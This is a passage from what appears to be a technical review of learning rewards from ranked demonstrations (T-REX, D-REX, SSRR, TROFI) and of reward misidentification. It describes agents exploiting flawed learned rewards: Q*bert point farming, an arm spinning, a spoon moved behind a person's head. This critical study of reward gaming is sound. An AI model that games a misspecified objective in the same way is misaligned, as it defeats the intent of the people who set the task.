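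The demonstrators were easy to beat, however. Brown and colleagues compared T-REX's results with those of an earlier method that combined demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels. The earlier method's demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those used for T-REX. In Seaquest, the best of them scored 101,120, while T-REX reached 747. But the earlier method beat its own best demonstration in only three of nine games, and T-REX needed no more than 66 comparisons per game. The experiments therefore show that T-REX can improve on weak demonstrators with very little supervision, but not that it plays well by ordinary standards.

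### Extrapolation plots

An agent's score depends on both the learned reward and the training that follows. To examine the reward separately, Brown and colleagues plotted each trajectory's learned return against its true return, with the learned return rescaled to the same range. Some trajectories were far better than any demonstration. If the reward extrapolates well, learned return keeps rising with true return beyond the demonstrators' range.

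They did so in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Brown and colleagues searched a set of Space Invaders screens for the one with the highest learned reward. It showed every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact, although no demonstrator had ever destroyed all the aliens. Learned and true returns were less closely related for Ant, which fits the robot's poor performance.

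The plots for Hero, Pong and Q*bert also showed a weaker relationship, with different results in each game. In Hero, a maze game that involves blowing up walls, rescuing people and fighting enemies, the agent scored zero. The learned reward made some sense, since the screen it rated lowest showed a bomb killing the player's character, but Brown and colleagues could not easily interpret the screen it rated highest.

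In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games with no clear win or loss. Every demonstrator had lost, so the ranking contained only worse and better defeats. A player who loses less badly tends to keep the game going longer, so length was a good guide to rank even though it is not the aim of the game. The agent's score of −2.0 still beat the best demonstration because it avoided a heavy defeat, but an agent would need a different reward to learn to win.

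In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its steps while a snake called Coily chases them. The agent learned to score points by repeatedly luring Coily off the edge, and Brown and colleagues note that it reached high scores without clearing any levels. No demonstrator had done this. The highest-rated Q*bert screen came from the second level, which the agent never reached. Its score, 40 times that of the best demonstration, is therefore weak evidence that the reward captured the demonstrators' intention.

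The plots are also limited because they test the reward only on recorded trajectories. An agent trained on the reward searches for whatever scores highly and may reach states that no recording contains. T-REX fixes its reward before the agent starts training. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps refining a learned scoring model with the agent's own runs during training.

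### Rankings with mistakes in them

Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking errors T-REX could tolerate by taking the nine worst Hopper runs in their true order and randomly swapping neighbours. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs, or about five of 36, were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours mostly confuses runs of similar quality, so a judge who sometimes mistook a terrible run for a good one might do more damage at the same error rate.

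The workers' labels were a harder test. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short description of each game's goal, watched two videos and chose the better performance or "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and took the most common one. They dropped ties and pairs for which "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. They describe the labels as 63% to 88% accurate, although the accuracy for Enduro in their full results is 58.6%, not far above guessing.

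T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy alone does not explain which ones. The Beam Rider score did not drop with 63% of the labels correct, while the Pong score fell from −2 to −13 with almost 80% correct. Which pairs the workers got wrong probably matters, and some of the variation may be luck, since only the best of three seeds was reported.

Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the same robot runs without a judge. They assumed that an agent improves as it trains, so they ranked its later runs above its earlier ones. The results were close to those from the true ranking on most sets, as the robot table shows. They report that this version beat both imitation methods everywhere except on Ant's larger set, but their figures contain another exception, since GAIL travelled further with the 18 Hopper runs (12.6 against 11.2). The test also still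 depended partly on the true reward, because they had used true returns to choose the runs in each set.

### Human demonstrations

Runs from a half-trained agent are convenient because they differ mostly in how far the agent had progressed. People play in more varied ways, so Brown and colleagues took playthroughs by human novices from a public dataset, chose 12 with different scores for each of five games, and ranked them by score.

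| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 |

The two failures involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Brown and colleagues saw the same difficulty in Hero. *SPLASH!* (2025), which presents a method for long tasks, also names Montezuma's Revenge and Hero as games in which T-REX struggles to learn a good reward.

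A score of zero does not prove that the reward was bad, because the agent may never have reached the states with high learned reward. For Hero, the extrapolation plot suggests that the reward was at fault. Brown and colleagues published no such plot for Montezuma's Revenge, so the cause there could be either a bad reward or a failure to reach those states.

### Later tests on control tasks

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, compared their own method with T-REX. They generated 100 demonstrations per task from a suboptimal agent and sorted them into four quality levels for T-REX. They also ran a simpler version in which the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen quantities, such as a lunar lander's position, speed and angle. The table shows average true returns.

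| Task | Average demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with hand-chosen quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 891 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | 173 | −569 | −310 |

The original version of T-REX beat the average demonstration on three tasks and did far worse on the other three. On Hopper and HalfCheetah it stayed below the best demonstrations, which scored 3,441 and 1,483. These results are less favourable than those of 2019, though Shah and colleagues did little tuning and another team might have got better results from T-REX. When the demonstrations came from software, choosing the relevant quantities by hand made the lander land well instead of crashing. This suggests that part of the difficulty was working out what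 the reward should depend on.

In the pole-balancing task, the agent kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. The score did not reflect this extra movement, which Shah and colleagues argue a demonstrator might find unacceptable. Strongly optimising a learned reward tends to improve one or a few aspects of behaviour and make the others worse.

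All the rankings in the main 2019 experiments came from true returns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a test with people's preferences on a landing task. Agents trained on rewards fitted with a pairwise cross-entropy loss, the kind T-REX uses, reached the landing pad in 50% of attempts on average, compared with 100% for agents trained on the environment's own reward. The figure was 70% with a new loss, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

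T-REX has done better in a surgical task with a more regular structure. In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) taught a robot to move a heated cutting tool to the points where two pieces of tissue join. They generated demonstrations with a deliberately poor motion planner and ranked them using a hand-written reward that increased as the tool approached a joining point. In two simulated versions of the task, the T-REX agent succeeded about 80% of the time. An agent trained directly on the hand-written reward succeeded about 85% of the time in one version and almost 90% in the other.

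The number of comparisons needed varied widely. One simulated task, in which the tool had to reach two spheres, took 6,525 ranked pairs to reach 80% success. The other, with a single joining point under a flap of tissue, took only 815. After transfer to a real robot and beef muscle, the system completed five of seven trials. In the other two, the tool stopped just short of its target because the camera data looked too different from the simulation.

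### Labelling a fixed dataset: TROFI

In the experiments so far, the new agent could practise in the environment. Offline reinforcement learning removes that possibility, and the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. It normally needs a reward for every recorded step. Game companies have many recordings of players but often no such rewards. Sestini and colleagues published TROFI (Trajectory-Ranked Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning) in June 2025 to fill this gap. The method has three steps:

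1. Rank some of the recorded trajectories and fit a T-REX reward to the ranking.
2. Use that reward to label every step in the dataset.
3. Train a policy on the labelled data with an offline algorithm called TD3+BC, which seeks high reward while staying close to the recorded actions.

Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 datasets of recorded robot behaviour and one from a 3D city game. The rankings again came from true returns rather than from people. TROFI's normalised scores totalled 1,051.9 across all 13 datasets, compared with 1,026.4 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 616.4 for copying the recorded actions. They conclude that ranking a few trajectories can replace a hand-engineered reward.

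Their figures support the slightly weaker claim that TROFI roughly matches the true reward. For each dataset, they ranked the share of trajectories that had worked best in preliminary experiments. On the 12 robot datasets, this gives TROFI a total of 1,017 points, against 992 for the true reward. If we instead add up their results for one fixed share (5%, 10%, 50% or all of the trajectories), TROFI's total is between 960 and 987. The results also varied between datasets. With the best share, TROFI scored 86.1 on one Hopper dataset, against 64.2 for the true reward, but 52.7 against 78.1 on a walker dataset.

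The city game is a weak test of the learned reward's quality. TROFI scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4, but copying the recorded actions scored 33.8 and a constant reward scored 33.1. Random rewards cut the score to 17.5, so a bad reward does harm in this game. But a constant reward carries no information about the task and still did almost as well as the learned one, so TROFI's result does not show that the ranking was needed. On the robot datasets, the constant reward reached only about 436 points in total, so the learned reward clearly contributed there.

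To imitate human error, Sestini and colleagues randomly moved 20% of the trajectories in the ranking. The score fell only from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the game. The HalfCheetah result is encouraging, but the game is again a weak test.

On a group of difficult tasks with a simulated robot hand, TROFI scored 128.4 in total, against 706.6 for copying. Training with the true reward scored only 124.0, so the ranking cannot be the main cause of the low score. When Sestini and colleagues kept the T-REX reward but replaced TD3+BC with another offline algorithm, IQL, the total rose to 588.3.

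Further measurements support Sestini and colleagues' view that a learned reward can beat the true one by making future returns easier to estimate. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the correlation between estimated and actual discounted returns was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. On a walker dataset where the true reward produced the better agent, it also gave the higher correlation (0.53 against 0.45). Sestini and colleagues call these findings initial, and they could not explain why ranking fewer trajectories sometimes worked better than ranking them all.

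### Diagnosing computer faults

T-REX has also been applied to agents built on language models. In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) used it at IBM on agents that look for the cause of failures in computer systems. They collected 819 investigations, good and bad, with 12,079 steps in total. Another language model scored each investigation by comparing it with the known cause, and these scores determined the ranking.

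Yang and colleagues reduced each step to a small description of what the agent had found and which component it examined next. They fitted a T-REX reward to these descriptions and trained a policy offline. The policy advised the language model during an investigation by suggesting components to examine, discarding unpromising ones or changing their order. The researchers did not retrain the language model.

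On six test scenarios, each repeated 15 times, agents with this advice ranked higher on average than agents without it. They also ranked higher than agents whose advice came from copying past investigations or from a policy trained on a single reward at the end. The last comparison is slightly uneven because the final reward recorded only whether the agent found the right component, while the T-REX ranking also reflected how well the agent traced the fault from cause to symptom. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the more informative scores rather than from spreading credit over individual steps.

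## Producing rankings automatically by adding noise

T-REX needs a judge to rank the demonstrations, or a substitute such as the order in which an agent produced them during training. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes this requirement with Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). A program learns to copy the demonstrator, then runs repeatedly with more and more random actions mixed in. If more randomness makes the behaviour worse, the runs can be ranked from least to most random.

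Researchers call such methods *self-supervised*, meaning that the ranking comes from the injected noise, with no judge and no access to any task reward. The term is used differently in SORS, which ranks an agent's runs by the task's sparse reward.

### From a copied policy to ranked runs

D-REX has six steps:

1. Record demonstrations, including the demonstrator's actions.
2. Train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. This is behavioural cloning.
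3. Run the cloned policy at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
4. Rank each run above every run with more noise. Runs with the same noise level count as equal.
5. Fit a reward function to the ranking with the T-REX loss.
6. Train a new agent on that reward.

Brown and colleagues started with one 1,000-step demonstration for each simulated robot and ten demonstrations for each Atari game. They ran each cloned policy 100 times, with five runs at each of 20 noise levels for the robots and 20 runs at each of five levels for the Atari games. Unlike T-REX, D-REX cannot learn its reward from video alone, because cloning needs the demonstrator's actions and the noisy policies must be run in the environment.

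Features that are equally common at all noise levels cancel out in the T-REX loss, so the noise helps separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

The method needed some adjustments. For the robots, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable. For Atari, they used 2% noise as the lowest level because a cloned policy without randomness often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it might never release a new ball. They also added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the new agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a small reward at every step. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward.

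### When more noise means worse behaviour

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that performance falls as noise rises. A simplified calculation supports this. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are many possible actions. At noise level ε, it then makes a mistake with probability

1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = 0.6, mistakes rise from 40% of steps without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and about 100% at ε = 1. The calculation counts mistakes but not how much each one hurts performance, which can vary greatly between states. Brown and colleagues therefore measured performance directly on two robots and seven Atari games, and found that it fell almost steadily as noise increased.

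The assumption fails if the demonstrator is worse than random, since random actions can then improve the behaviour. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) mixed such demonstrations with better ones for a reaching arm and the Ant robot. D-REX performed poorly on both tasks, and they suggest this was because its rankings were incorrect. T-REX also did poorly, even though it received true rankings for 5% of the demonstrations, so incorrect rankings may not fully explain the result.

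*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) describes two further weaknesses. Noise has little effect while a robot is idle but can ruin a manoeuvre, so two runs with the same amount of noise may differ greatly in quality. Some behaviour is also worse than random. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards scores lower. Noisy runs may never include this kind of failure, so the reward function may be trained without examples of it.

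The point in a run at which noise is added can also matter. *PROF* (2025) selects reward functions partly by whether they give low returns to noisy copies of expert runs. It leaves the last transition of each run unaltered. Noise there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

Long competitive games cause another problem, which *SPLASH!* illustrates with teams of boats playing capture the flag. If two very noisy runs both end in defeat, D-REX may rank a segment from the end of the less noisy run, when the team is losing, above one from the start of the other, when the score is still level. *SPLASH!* instead compares whole runs and drops pairs whose noise ranking contradicts the score or outcome. Its reward tracked gains and losses during a game more closely than D-REX's did, but the method needs the score or outcome as well as the noise level. Pan and colleagues also warn that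 performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. Even a correct noise ranking does not guarantee a good reward, because the T-REX loss can still credit states that merely accompany good behaviour.

### Two theoretical results

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees an agent will outperform its demonstrator. Assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The agent's expected return under the true reward then exceeds the demonstrations' average return if

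J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here J* is the return of an optimal policy, J_D is the demonstrations' average return, and e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The term d measures how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal, as the largest difference between the agent's discounted total of any feature and the optimal policy's.

For example, let γ be 0.99 and the largest error 0.01. The last term is then 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 2 + d. This is a modest requirement if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the return can then be at most 100. But with an error of 0.1, the last term rises to 20. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to satisfy because it leaves more room for improvement. However, nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, and the condition does not establish that rankings produced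 by adding noise make e small.

The second result concerns how quickly rankings eliminate wrong rewards. Knowing only the best policy can leave a great deal open. If an agent has three options, a reward of 1 for the best and 0 for the other two identifies the right choice, even if one of the others is disastrous. A ranking of all three rules this reward out. More generally, each ranked pair requires the better run to have the higher weighted sum, which excludes every set of weights on one side of a plane. If the planes are random, each pair removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates. To eliminate x% of them takes about

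k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

pairs, which means four pairs for 90% and seven for 99%.

The proof assumes a finite set of candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and pairs drawn at random from all correctly ranked pairs of possible trajectories. Brown and colleagues say this sampling is infeasible in practice and offer noisy runs as a way to get varied comparisons. But runs from one cloned policy tend to resemble each other, and a pair that differs in the same way as an earlier pair rules out no further candidates. The logarithmic result is therefore a best case rather than an estimate of how many noisy runs D-REX needs.

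### How D-REX performed

The table compares D-REX with the best demonstration, the cloned policy and GAIL. Each learned result is an average over 20 runs for the best of three random seeds. The last column shows the results for an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloned policy | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | not tested |
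| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task but Pong. On HalfCheetah, the cloned policy was much worse than the demonstration it copied, but its noisy runs still produced a useful reward. On Hopper, D-REX's score varied widely (standard deviation 1,574) and GAIL did better. The Q*bert score came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

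Brown and colleagues included the constant reward because D-REX, like T-REX, passes its Atari rewards through a sigmoid that makes them all positive, so the agent might have learned only to stay alive. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, agents trained on the constant reward alone beat the best demonstration, so survival may explain much of the gain there. Enduro and Seaquest give stronger evidence that the ranking helped, because a player can prolong those games by doing nothing, and agents learned almost nothing from the constant reward.

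### Equal steps of noise, unequal losses

Ranking runs by noise level shows which run was noisier, but not how much worse the noise made it. Suppose the cloned policy always steps right in the corridor of five cells. At 50% noise it steps right three quarters of the time, because half of its random steps also go right. At 100% noise it steps right half the time. It needs 4 steps to reach the goal without noise, and on average about 7 at 50% noise and 20 at 100%. Raising the noise from 0 to 50% therefore adds about 3 steps, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds about 13.

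The table gives each noise level one run of average length and a true reward of −1 per step, without discounting.

| Noise | True return | Place in the ranking | Returns favoured by the pairwise loss | Targets for regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 50% | −7 | 2 | −12 | −7 |
| 100% | −20 | 3 | −20 | −20 |

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) proved the result in the fourth column. If the best and worst returns are fixed, the pairwise loss is lowest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them. The loss on the two pairs that involve the middle run is about 0.049 at the true value of −7 and 0.0007 at −12. The best spacing doesn't depend on the noise levels, so it would be the same for runs at 0%, 1% and 100% noise as for runs at 0%, 50% and 100%.

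The spacing between returns matters when outcomes are uncertain. A 50% chance each of the best and worst runs has an expected return of −12, so an agent should prefer the middle run at −7. Under the returns in the fourth column, the two options tie. Regression, which fits the learned returns to numerical targets, preserves the difference between the options if the targets are right.

The proof assumes that the middle return can take any value, but a reward function is more constrained. If it has to give every step in the corridor the same reward, its returns are always in the ratio 4 to 7 to 20, so their spacing is correct even with the pairwise loss. Similarly, a network can hardly give very different returns to runs at 0% and 1% noise that contain almost the same states. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much harm the pairwise loss does in practice.

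### Regression onto a fitted curve

Chen and colleagues' alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates how performance drops as noise increases before it fits its own reward function. It first uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a reward function to distinguish the policy's trajectories from the demonstrations. SSRR then runs this policy at different noise levels and scores each run with AIRL's reward.

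In the second phase, it fits an S-shaped *noise-performance curve* to those scores:

σ(η) = c/(1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level. The four parameters set the curve's height, steepness, horizontal position and vertical position. Fitting a smooth curve averages out erratic scores from the initial reward.

The third phase trains a new reward function to make each run's learned return match the curve, by minimising the average of

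(learned return − σ(η))².

SSRR also trains on segments, giving each one a target proportional to its length. A 100-step segment of a 1,000-step run gets a tenth of the run's target, as if the reward were spread evenly over the run.

AIRL's reward is most reliable for the policy it was trained with, and less reliable for noisy versions of that policy. Chen and colleagues therefore also added noise to the policy during AIRL training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

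To justify the S-shape, they measured how noise affected trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks. The fitted curves had an average R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The S-shaped curve has four adjustable parameters, which gives it an obvious advantage in this comparison. The agents had also trained to convergence on the true reward, so the measurements do not show that a policy imitating a poor demonstrator deteriorates in the same way. *SPLASH!* objects that a curve chosen in advance may bias the estimated returns, and that the adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to work badly on high-dimensional problems.

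### SSRR against D-REX

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by the correlation between learned and true returns. They also swapped the noisy runs, which helps separate the effect of regression from the effect of better data. The figures are averages over five trials.

| Task | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX with cloned runs | SSRR with cloned runs | D-REX with Noisy-AIRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
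| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 |

On Hopper, the data mattered more than the loss. Regression and classification both failed with runs from the cloned policy, and both did well with runs from Noisy-AIRL. On Ant, regression was far better than classification with the Noisy-AIRL runs but only slightly better with the cloned ones. Neither the new loss nor the new data alone explains SSRR's advantage.

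The agents' scores under the true reward also favoured SSRR:

| Task | Average demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the agent on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one. A user without the true reward could not make that choice and would probably get worse scores. The researchers also kept Hopper and Ant runs going after the robot fell. Otherwise a run's return would have depended almost entirely on its length, and a constant reward would have looked nearly perfect.

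A robot arm also learned a topspin table tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations using SSRR. Its successful shots were on average 32% faster than the demonstrated ones. The SSRR policy succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for the AIRL policy.

In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues replaced noise with deliberate handicaps. They trained several AIRL policies with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on the network's weights, and assumed that a greater handicap meant worse behaviour. With the weight penalty, the correlation on HalfCheetah reached 0.996 and the agent scored 8,022. On Ant, the agents from all three variants scored about 950, below the average demonstration at 1,298, even though the reward learned with fewer demonstrations had a correlation of 0.941. A close match on recorded runs therefore did not ensure that an agent could learn from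 the reward.

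## Why a correct ranking can still teach the wrong reward

A ranking can be correct without showing why the better runs were better. If two features rise together in all the recorded runs, a reward for either one fits the ranking. An agent trained on the learned reward can then raise one feature without the other, so it matters which one the reward depends on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learned reward predicts unseen comparisons well, but an agent that optimises it does badly under the true reward. This can happen even when the data contains many good runs, unlike the failure that occurs when an agent has not yet had any success.

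### Two rewards that fit the same ranking

Suppose the aim of a game is to score points by shooting targets. A judge ranks three runs, A, B and C, by their points, and the better players also happen to survive longer. The last two rows of the table show behaviour that no demonstrator tried.

| Run | Points | Seconds survived | Return at 1 per point | Return at 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
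| A (worst) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| C (best) | 3 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| New: attack | 8 | 25 | 8 | 2.5 |
| New: hide | 0 | 120 | 0 | 12 |

Both rewards rank all three pairs correctly and have the same total loss of 0.75, so they cannot be distinguished by training on these runs, however long it continues. But an agent trained on the first reward learns to attack, while one trained on the second learns to hide.

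Gradient descent does not necessarily favour points over time. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of points and tens of seconds. The two inputs are equal in every ranked run, so their weights start at zero and stay equal as they grow. Hiding then earns 12 times the shared weight and attacking earns 10.5 times, so the agent hides. If time is measured in seconds instead, its weight grows ten times as fast as the weight on points, and time accounts for about 99% of each ranked run's learned return. The learned reward therefore depends on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with the judge's preference.

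One suitable comparison would separate the two rewards. If the judge also ranks a run with 1 point and 40 seconds below C, the reward for time orders that pair incorrectly. T-REX learned a reward that favored long games of Pong because its demonstrations had the same kind of gap.

### A counterexample with three actions

In the shooting game, the right reward at least ties for the best fit. Kim and colleagues constructed a case in which it loses. An agent makes a single choice among three actions. Action 1 has a true reward of 1, and actions 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. There are four demonstrators:

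- a good one, who always picks action 1;
- two identical mediocre ones, who pick action 1 with a small probability ρ and otherwise action 2;
- a bad one, who always picks action 3.

The data contain three comparisons, in which the good demonstrator and each of the mediocre ones beat the bad one. All three labels are correct. The learned rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. Scoring each demonstrator by expected reward gives the T-REX loss

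L = 2 log(1 + exp(−(ρr₁ + (1 − ρ)r₂ − r₃))) + log(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₃))).

Any reward for action 3 reduces the winner's lead in all three comparisons, so the best fit sets r₃ to zero. That leaves one unit to divide between actions 1 and 2. Reward for action 1 mainly helps the good demonstrator's single comparison, while reward for action 2 helps the two mediocre ones. With ρ = 0.05, the losses are:

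| r₁, r₂, r₃ | Lead of each mediocre demonstrator | Lead of the good demonstrator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true reward) | 0.05 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.35 |

The reward in the last row has the lowest loss of any permitted reward, but an agent trained on it always picks action 2 and earns no true reward. It does not rank all the pairs correctly, because it ties the good demonstrator with the bad one. The true reward ranks all three pairs correctly but has a higher loss, because the loss also depends on the margin within each pair.

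The failure occurs only when the mediocre behaviour appears twice in the data and nobody has compared it with the good behaviour. With ρ = 0.05, changing either condition makes the agent choose action 1. If there is only one mediocre demonstrator, the best fit gives about 0.59 to action 1 and 0.41 to action 2. If both remain but the judge also ranks the good demonstrator above one of them, action 1 gets more than 0.9. The fixed total of 1 makes the error larger by forcing the actions to compete, but even without it, gradient descent from zero in small steps gives action 2 a lead over action 1 that settles at about 0.6.

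The result proves that the T-REX loss can fail badly even when the labels are correct, but not that it usually does. T-REX normally draws its pairs from a complete ranking, which would include the missing comparison. Kim and colleagues' method also starts with different information. It requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and it keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits. In the counterexample, the good demonstrator's limit is zero, which means this demonstrator is optimal and immediately rules out the wrong reward. The three comparisons do not contain this information.

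These limits are often unknown, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. They tested the method on a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They left out the ranking-based method, saying that it performed worse and needed strict rankings, so the results don't measure how often T-REX would fail in this way.

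### High accuracy, poor agents

Tien and colleagues looked for reward misidentification in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They mixed random actions into an expert agent's behaviour to get runs of varied quality, as D-REX does with a cloned policy. They labelled every pair by comparing the runs' true returns. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 runs. They fitted a reward network with the pairwise loss, then trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

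| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned return of agent trained on learned reward | Learned return of agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the failing agents scored higher than the competent ones under the learned reward. They had optimised that reward successfully, so they failed because the reward was wrong, not because they were poorly trained.

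The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recorded runs, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher true reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recordings, but the agent could spin far faster than any recorded arm, and the speed term then outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, therefore ranked the runs about as well as the true distance did. The agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head because this kept reducing the signed distance.

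Testing accuracy on unseen pairs could not reveal these errors, because those pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the states used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that agents visited during training (0.707 against 0.598).

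Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding but only from 4% to 10% in reaching, and scratching stayed near zero. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the true reward. Scratching improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that indicated a successful scratch.

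Missing inputs can be as harmful as irrelevant ones. When the reward network could not observe the food, the feeding agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent that also could not observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

HalfCheetah was an exception, because with the two larger datasets the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse agent. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. T-REX's success on that robot may therefore be weak evidence that it works on tasks with more complicated goals.

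### Frozen and updated rewards

T-REX trains its agent on a *frozen* reward, fitted only to behaviour recorded beforehand, so nothing corrects the reward if it is too high in states the agent reaches during training. An *updated* reward is also fitted to comparisons that include the agent's new behaviour. In the shooting game, if the agent hid for 120 seconds, the judge could compare that run with C. C has three more points but is 90 seconds shorter, so ranking it higher would raise the weight on points and lower the weight on time.

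Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The learned reward then captured only part of the true reward, and agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so volleys repeated the same sequence endlessly.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward networks that had already produced successful agents and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of nine games than agents whose reward was updated during training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their learned return rose sharply while their game score fell sharply. When the reward was updated, this mismatch was only temporary.

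An updated reward that works for one agent may work poorly for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) varied how long a HalfCheetah agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced a better agent but a worse reward for training new agents from scratch. The comparisons had come to cover mostly good running, so the reward probably gave little guidance to an agent that couldn't yet run.

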